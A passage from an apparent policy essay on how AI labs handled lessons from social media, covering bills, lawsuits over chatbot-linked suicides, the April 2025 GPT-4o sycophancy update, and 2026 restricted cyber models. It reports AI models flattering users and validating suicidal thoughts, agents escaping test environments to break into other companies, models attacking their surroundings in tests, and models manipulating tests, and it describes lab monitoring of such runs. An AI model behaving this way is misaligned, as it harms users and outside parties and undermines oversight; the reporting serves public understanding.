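| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |

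None of them was law, and any bill would still need Trump's signature. Schiff's is a fairer test of OpenAI than SB 1047 was, because it comes closest to what Altman described in 2023 and OpenAI can't object that a state is doing the federal government's job.

### The FTC and the Digital Services Act

Meanwhile, regulators were investigating AI companies under laws they had used against the platforms. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. The subpoenas, which are requests for evidence and not findings of wrongdoing, reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had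 received similar demands.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include breaking a public promise about a product. Facebook settled a case over broken privacy promises in 2012 and was fined $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. The same power gives voluntary commitments on AI some legal force, but it perversely puts companies that promise more at greater legal risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, which scored highest for publishing evidence of their safety work, have also given investigators the most to check.

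In Europe, ChatGPT already falls at least partly under the Digital Services Act, the 2022 law written for platforms. Much of the Act concerns material that users supply, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot that writes its own answers. It fits ChatGPT's search function more easily. The EU's AI Act of 2024 notes that a chatbot can serve as a search engine if it searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million for a "very large" search engine.

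Even after the service crosses that threshold, the strictest duties apply only if the European Commission designates it, which the Commission was still considering in early 2026. A designated company must pay for an independent audit, give approved researchers access to data, and assess each year how its service might spread illegal content or harm elections, children and fundamental rights. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Designation would legally require OpenAI to do several things it had so far done by choice, including some of the work on elections that it and the platforms had promised together in Munich.

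## Chatbots, teenagers and the pursuit of engagement

At the May 2023 hearing, Altman gave the Senate another reason to treat ChatGPT differently from social media. He said OpenAI did not try to maximise engagement (the time and attention people give a product) and was so short of chips that it would rather people used ChatGPT less. By the end of 2026, nine states and dozens of individuals were suing the company, and many of them alleged that it had designed ChatGPT to keep people talking to it.

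Parents and legislators had been making this complaint about social media for years. In 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen made front-page news by leaking documents in which the company's own researchers linked Instagram to worse body image among some teenage girls.

### How a chatbot learns to flatter

AI researchers call a model sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear, even when that is false or bad for them. Training can produce this behavior without anyone intending it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that score well, and the score usually combines several signals, which may include whether users pressed the thumbs-up button.

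Suppose a user describes a bad plan to quit his job. An honest reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total score and approval 20%, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.74. If the developer raises the weight on approval to 40% and changes nothing else, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.74.

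In 2023 Anthropic researchers reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Cheng and colleagues later ran experiments with about 1,600 people. Those who got flattering advice from a model on a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated the advice more highly and were more inclined to use the model again.

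A company can also end up with a flattering model without training it on user approval, if it tests several versions on users and keeps the one they return to most. Facebook's ranking of posts had a similar flaw, because it rewarded comments, and people commented on posts that made them angry. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes something new for each user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

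On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

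OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check.

Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no test for it among the tests it used to decide whether to release a model. It launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

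OpenAI acknowledged that the safety tests able to stop a release dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. These tests hardly covered cases where the model encouraged the delusions of a user who had broken no rules.

OpenAI described its mistake as misreading feedback rather than chasing engagement. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version OpenAI chose had made users more likely to come back each day, and that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned against it. The two accounts are compatible, because a company that measures success by return visits can choose a manipulative model without intending to manipulate anyone.

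After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. The promise was a real check on the company's incentives, but OpenAI would still decide when to apply it. According to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff that October that a safer version was not connecting with users, and set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

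Users also made the change harder. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people protested at losing a companion that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### How many users are at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people, the figure given in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). OpenAI gave the same percentage for users who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It estimated that 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations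 are hard to count.

These figures don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. About 1.4% of American adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so a service this large will have many suicidal users whatever it does. But at this scale, small differences in how a model replies can affect many people. OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as it should in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the version launched that August.

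The best early evidence on heavy use comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025. In one, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. The study randomly assigned people to a text or voice version and to kinds of conversation, but not to an amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. In the other study, an automated analysis of millions of conversations found that emotional use was concentrated among a small group of heavy users. An average over all users would hide harm to that group, and the A/B tests have the same weakness.

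### The lawsuits over Character.AI and ChatGPT

Character.AI is an app for chatting with fictional characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google, which later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot modelled on a Game of Thrones character, and that it had held sexualised conversations with him and encouraged him to kill himself. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticised the app's memory, which she said captured a psychiatric profile of children.

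The plaintiff alleged that Google decided in 2021 not to launch LaMDA, the model behind Character.AI, after employees warned that people might read too much meaning into its words. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway found that this could support an inference that Google knew the later app was defective, and she let most of the case proceed. A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish what had happened.

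In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, ABC 17 News reported. The terms weren't immediately available. No jury heard the evidence, so the claim that the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death remains unproven.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the firms representing them, alleges that ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

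OpenAI denied responsibility, telling the court that Adam had got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line many times and still do harm in its other replies. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which a distressed and attached user is likely to have.

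After a hearing in January, the Superior Court of California (2026) coordinated the Raine case with others against OpenAI, although the family opposed this. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the lawyers' motion were about deaths. Only two of the dead were under 18, and the oldest was 48.

Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that lawyers expected at least 50. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December. A central question was whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a product, the families may be able to win by proving that a defect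 caused harm, even if OpenAI was not careless. The newest plaintiffs include Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), that ChatGPT had led his son to believe someone of his character was bound to suffer.

State governments also sued OpenAI. Florida filed in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October with suits that shared lawyers and long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states mainly accuse the company of promising safety it did not deliver. The states also cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and dependency, and they accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Whatever its effect on the labs, the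 backlash against social media clearly influenced these lawyers, since both claims closely follow the states' earlier case against Meta.

### Why Section 230 may not protect a chatbot

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* sets out three tests a platform must pass for Section 230 protection: it must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information. The third test is the problem for a chatbot, because if a stranger on Facebook encourages a teenager to hurt himself, the stranger wrote the message, but if ChatGPT does so, no other person wrote the reply.

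Reason reports that Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not cover the makers of such systems. Character.AI never invoked it in the Garcia case, and an expert told Fortune (2025) that the company seemed to be acknowledging that the defence would probably fail. Still, no court had settled the question, and a company could argue that its model only repeats or summarises what other people wrote.

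Two rulings on Meta's advertisements in March 2026 show where courts may limit Section 230 protection. In one, the court refused protection because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write the ads. The court granted it in the other, where the plaintiffs complained about how Meta's algorithm had spread the ads. Goldman (2026) reports that the first case later failed anyway because federal securities law overrode the claims. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also finds judges more reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI, at least early in a case.

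AI companies can still invoke the First Amendment. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech "at this stage", but she let Character.AI rely on its users' right to receive speech, according to the Free Speech Center. She treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in its conversations.

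Goldman calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also thinks the words a model generates are obviously speech. He has a point about companion chatbots, whose main feature is conversation. But some design choices, such as a time limit or a training signal based on clicks, can be described without judging any particular sentence, and these choices matter most for engagement.

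### The social media verdicts of 2026

Social media companies were meanwhile losing cases over design, despite Section 230. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a woman who had used social media compulsively since early childhood and suffered from depression and anxiety. It awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Another jury found against Meta in New Mexico that month, and in August a judge there ordered the company to pay $567 million and change how young people can use its platforms (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

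State attorneys general took Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August. The company settled eight days later for up to $17.1 billion, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas brought the total to about $18 billion, more than three times the fine over Cambridge Analytica.

The settlement's most important terms limit engagement. By default, teenagers would get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent could lift these limits, according to the California Attorney General. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) points out that the limits would be legally binding, whereas Meta could abandon a voluntary policy at any time. The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it.

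These results don't prove that social media caused a general decline in teenagers' mental health. A jury decides one person's case on the evidence presented to it, and a company that settles may only be avoiding a larger risk. Plaintiffs also don't always win. In November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

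A family suing over a chatbot has one advantage over a family suing Instagram because it can use a transcript of everything the chatbot wrote to the person who died. Lawyers in a social media case must instead show the effect of thousands of posts by other people and of the system that chose them. But a transcript doesn't settle whether the chatbot caused the death, because suicide usually has several causes and OpenAI can point to the helpful messages in the same record.

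### Age checks, parental controls and new laws

Character.AI banned open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, the strictest response by any large chatbot company. OpenAI had introduced parental controls that September. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory, and get a warning if reviewers see signs of acute distress. The parent can't read the conversations. The teenager has to accept the link and can remove it later, but OpenAI tells the parent if they do.

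In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as their active hours and the age of their account. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the more restricted version, and a misclassified adult can prove their age with a selfie.

These measures are sensible, but they came late, and most do not change the product's incentives. Parental controls help only families that set them up, whereas Meta's new limits apply by default. Age checks do not protect adults, who accounted for three of the five deaths in the lawyers' motion.

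California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. An early version of the bill would also have banned unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. New York law similarly requires a procedure for suicidal users and reminders that the companion is not human.

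Meta's experience with teenagers on social media did not make it careful with chatbots. It had written detailed rules for its AI, as platforms had learned to do, but they allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters published extracts from the internal document in August 2025. Meta's legal and policy staff had approved it, and the company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

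### Advertising in ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman called advertising a last resort for OpenAI and said combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling". On 9 February 2026 the company began testing ads in ChatGPT for American adults who used the free version or the cheapest subscription. It promised to keep ads separate from answers and away from sensitive subjects such as mental health, and to show none to users it believed were under 18. It also said it did not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

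Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned the same day and published an essay in The New York Times titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles but worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. Facebook had at first promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, but dropped these promises as its advertising grew. She wrote that users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs partly because they thought it had no hidden motive.

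OpenAI replied that advertising supported its mission, and that it kept conversations private from advertisers and never sold them users' data. These commitments address concerns about privacy, but they don't remove the incentive to keep people talking, since longer conversations let a company show more ads and earn more.

Hitzig's essay is some of the clearest testimony that people inside a lab had learned from the techlash. In it, she also explains why she failed to change OpenAI's course, which is evidence that those lessons did not determine what the company did. Her alternatives included charging businesses more to subsidise free users, and giving an independent body binding power over how OpenAI uses conversational data.

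Anthropic promised that same month to keep Claude free of ads, arguing that ads would give it a reason to maximise engagement. The promise cost Anthropic less than it would have cost a company that relied on consumers, because Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses. Subscriptions don't entirely remove the incentive to maximise engagement, because customers who are attached to a chatbot are less likely to cancel.

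Other companies besides OpenAI sought to make money from users' conversations. The Tech Justice Law Project (2026) notes that Meta had announced it would use data from its AI products to target ads. A lawsuit accusing Perplexity, an AI search company, of disclosing chat transcripts for advertising might have tested the legality of such practices, but the plaintiff withdrew it.

### Why the labs copied one half of the lesson

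One explanation is timing. OpenAI wrote its first rules in 2019 and 2020, when the best-known scandals involved Russian trolls and a dishonest app developer. Both were outsiders who had abused a platform, and a usage policy is a natural response to that kind of abuse. By the time Haugen's documents turned attention to Facebook's own choices, OpenAI already had classifiers, bans and a list of forbidden uses.

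AI labs also had little to copy from the platforms. Platforms had specialist staff, written rules and software for dealing with bad users, but no comparable system for stopping a company from building a product that was too hard to put down. Trust-and-safety staff could remove a post but rarely had the authority to reject a feature that increased use. Labs that hired them took on this division of labour along with their skills.

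The commercial cost probably mattered most. Banning a spammer loses a company almost nothing, but rejecting an update that users like means giving up growth, and by 2025 OpenAI had strong competitors. Its testers had noticed the problem before launch, but the company had no rule that let their judgement outweigh a successful A/B test. Altman's belief that ChatGPT was not like social media may have made such a rule seem unnecessary. That belief was more plausible in 2023, when OpenAI had no ads and too few chips, than it was three years later.

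## Restricted frontier models and incidents before release, 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI had no rule that could stop it from launching a flattering model that its test users liked, but it did have one for models that could help someone make a weapon or break into well-defended computers. Such a rule depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back. Until 2026, OpenAI judged that none of its models had reached its thresholds for hacking, so for two years those thresholds had little effect.

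### How capability thresholds work

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In *AI Safety Part I*, Facebook's former security chief, Alex Stamos (2026), calls these levels "biosafety-style". Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels and must have the right containment before a dangerous organism arrives. Social media platforms, by contrast, mostly added rules after a harm had appeared.

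OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for each danger. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion did not meet this definition. The table compares these thresholds with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

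| Danger | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help to novices |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | Critical: helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one unaided |
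| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided |
| AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates the research |
| Sabotage by the AI | A trusted system with wide access could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely | No threshold, but under study |

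OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold. If it needs more evidence, experts try to misuse the model or outsiders run longer trials. The testers use a version that rarely refuses, to learn how much a determined attacker could get out of the model.

The results go to a group of OpenAI's leaders, who recommend what to do. Top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. So at both companies, the people responsible for growth also judge whether a model is safe enough to sell.

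A High model needs safeguards before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. Many of the safeguards are familiar from trust and safety, such as classifiers, user monitoring and threat intelligence. Others come from computer security, including bounties for finding weaknesses and protection of the model's weights against theft. OpenAI also credits Anthropic and Meta with some of its procedures, so by 2025 the labs were learning from each other. Both companies justify the thresholds by what future models might do. The only sign that the techlash influenced the thresholds is resemblance, which is the weakest grade of evidence.

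In February 2026 Anthropic changed its promise to pause when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, citing what it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings (Anthropic, 2026). The version in force in May 2025 had allowed a release only if the model was well below a threshold or the required safeguards were in place. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky expected some people to be upset at the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise them.

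Anthropic's argument is reasonable for one lab, but it would be bad for the industry if every lab made it. In its new policy, Anthropic tries to address this by promising to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. But it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds.

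### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated testing tools had run five million times.

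Anthropic's policy has thresholds only for the dangers the company chose to include, and cyberattacks are not among them. The list of changes since April has no such threshold either, so the company seems to have restricted Mythos on its own judgement.

Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It handled the flaws as security researchers usually do, telling the maintainers first and publishing details after a repair. For some unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the description is published after the repair, anyone can recompute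 the hash and confirm that Anthropic knew of the flaw in April. The developer Simon Willison accepted the case for restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to Financial Times reporting in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release.

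Seven days later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. The safeguards may have passed their last tests that week, but outsiders had little way to tell whether the danger had changed or Anthropic had only become more willing to accept it.

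The US government then suspended all access to Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, through an export control directive. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that on 6 October the company replaced its single level of special access with three, and that security professionals on any paid plan can apply for them.

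Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are the same underlying model. The public gets it with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and vetted defenders and life scientists get it with fewer. The price of Mythos also fell, from $25 to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) the model reads and from $125 to $40 per million it writes. Mythos had begun as a withheld model, but access to it now worked much like OpenAI's old arrangement for GPT-3, in which the lab approved some uses and refused others.

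This gives the labs a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A security firm outside the programme may lose customers to one inside it, and hospitals that were not invited have the same security flaws as those that were. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work.

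### Mythos Preview and GPT-2

The danger was much better documented than it had been with GPT-2. OpenAI had withheld that model because people might misuse it, and nine months later it had no strong evidence that anyone had. Anthropic could point to actual software flaws its model had found, some of which maintainers had already repaired. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to make its model sound formidable, as critics said of OpenAI in 2019, but the repaired flaws made its claims hard to dismiss as advertising.

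Anthropic's lead over rivals with Mythos was about as short as the useful delay for GPT-2, which Shevlane put at four to seven months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of June, and OpenAI began releasing a model with comparable or better hacking skills in September, five months after the April announcement. The delay remains useful until someone releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and OpenAI restricted its model's most dangerous uses.

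Defenders gained far more from Mythos than from the model OpenAI restricted in 2019, when researchers who wanted to build detectors for fake text were among those denied access. Defenders got Mythos first, and by early June 2026 the original partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

However, Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws that the models find. A volunteer who can check ten reports a week and receives fifty will be 400 behind after ten weeks. CyberScoop reports that three security organisations warned that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. It also reports that a separate Anthropic product, which uses a weaker public model, had helped to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start of a few months helps most when an organisation can install repairs quickly, and the organisations that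 can are usually those that were already best defended.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have been trained on the answers, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

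OpenAI's framework required it to halt further development at this point until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. The company had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. On 18 August it was still planning the update, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after a separate security incident, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

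OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI can fairly say that it made a real sacrifice by slowing down, and that it halted to put safeguards in place. But it worked out the requirements for a Critical model when it already had a nearly finished one waiting, and then judged for itself that the model met those requirements.

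OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities more tightly than its other abilities. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to get it within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities, and a programme for defenders called Daybreak Blue was to follow. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

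In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a request that gets past the model still has to get past separate classifiers. Even so, a lab can't rely on refusals alone. It also has to detect accounts that keep trying, a problem that social media platforms have long experience with.

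Restricting access to a model doesn't fix the software flaws it has already found. OpenAI was reporting the two flaws found in its own test to the software's maintainers, as Anthropic had done with the flaws Mythos found. A lab can watch how a customer uses a model and cut the customer off, but it can't monitor what someone does with the description of a flaw. Keeping the description secret protects users only temporarily, because other companies' models may soon find the same flaw.

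### Incidents during testing

Earlier in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had caused harm with an unreleased model. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI company. No customer was involved, so OpenAI had no account to ban.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products, which its own experiment lacked, would have prevented the break-in. Labs can easily make this mistake when testing for thresholds, because measuring a model's full ability requires removing the refusals that normally hold it back. A capable AI agent can do damage as soon as someone runs it with a route to the outside world, whereas a new social media feature harms hardly anyone until the company releases it to users.

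Before the incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it thought riskiest and did not cover every training and test run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and has separated risky experiments more strictly from the internet. The new system resembles a platform's moderation queue, except that it monitors the company's own models instead of users. Classifiers that need little computing power check everything and pass suspicious activity to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish in another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, equal to about a fifth of that used by the activity it covers, and a model can still do a great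 deal in an hour.

OpenAI also built a test modelled on the incident, in which agents given very hard tasks could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. (The launch page gives 48% for Sol on what appears to be the same test.) Astra's result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and the next failure may look different. Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to recognise and manipulate tests.

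Anthropic disclosed that its agents, like OpenAI's, had left test environments and hacked other systems, and a Meta model broke into another company that summer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of several labs. The incidents weaken the idea behind staged release and usage policies that a lab keeps people safe by deciding when and to whom to release a model.

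### The European Commission and the research exemption

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Since 2 August the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

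Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were taking tests. The exemption makes sense for its original purpose, which was to avoid regulating every university experiment.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. The first is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face's real systems. But this exception seems to cover planned trials, and OpenAI did not intend its test to reach outside systems. A better reply may be that the Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks from developing them as well as from selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic both have such models on the European market, though a court might still have to decide whether the duty covers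 an unreleased successor. If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could fine a lab for neglecting the risk that a customer will use its model to break into a company, but could not fine it if an unreleased model broke into a company on its own.

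## Arguments over whether platform lessons carry over to advanced AI

People were arguing about what AI labs could learn from the platforms' experience well before the break-ins of 2026, though most of them had chatbots in mind. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, thought nobody had to "start at square one", though he called moderation on the platforms "still awful".

### The case for learning from the platforms

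Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws five lessons from a career in trust and safety that included a period at TikTok. She argues that companies should put experts on people and cultures inside their safety teams instead of only consulting them, build safety in from the start, disclose failures before they leak, prepare for harms nobody predicted, and involve the people most likely to get hurt. Her best argument is that AI is spreading too fast for labs to take as long as the platforms did, which dealt with Islamic State's propaganda for years before they set up a formal way to share what they found.

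Vykhrest calls the potential harm from AI "qualitatively different" from that of platforms, because AI systems can act, escape control or help someone build a weapon. Most of her lessons still apply because they are general enough to apply to a drug company too. They are sound advice, but labs could have learned them from almost any dangerous industry. Her lesson about unpredicted harms is more doubtful. She writes that what matters is how quickly people detect such harm and respond, but a quick response is little use if the first event is a catastrophe.

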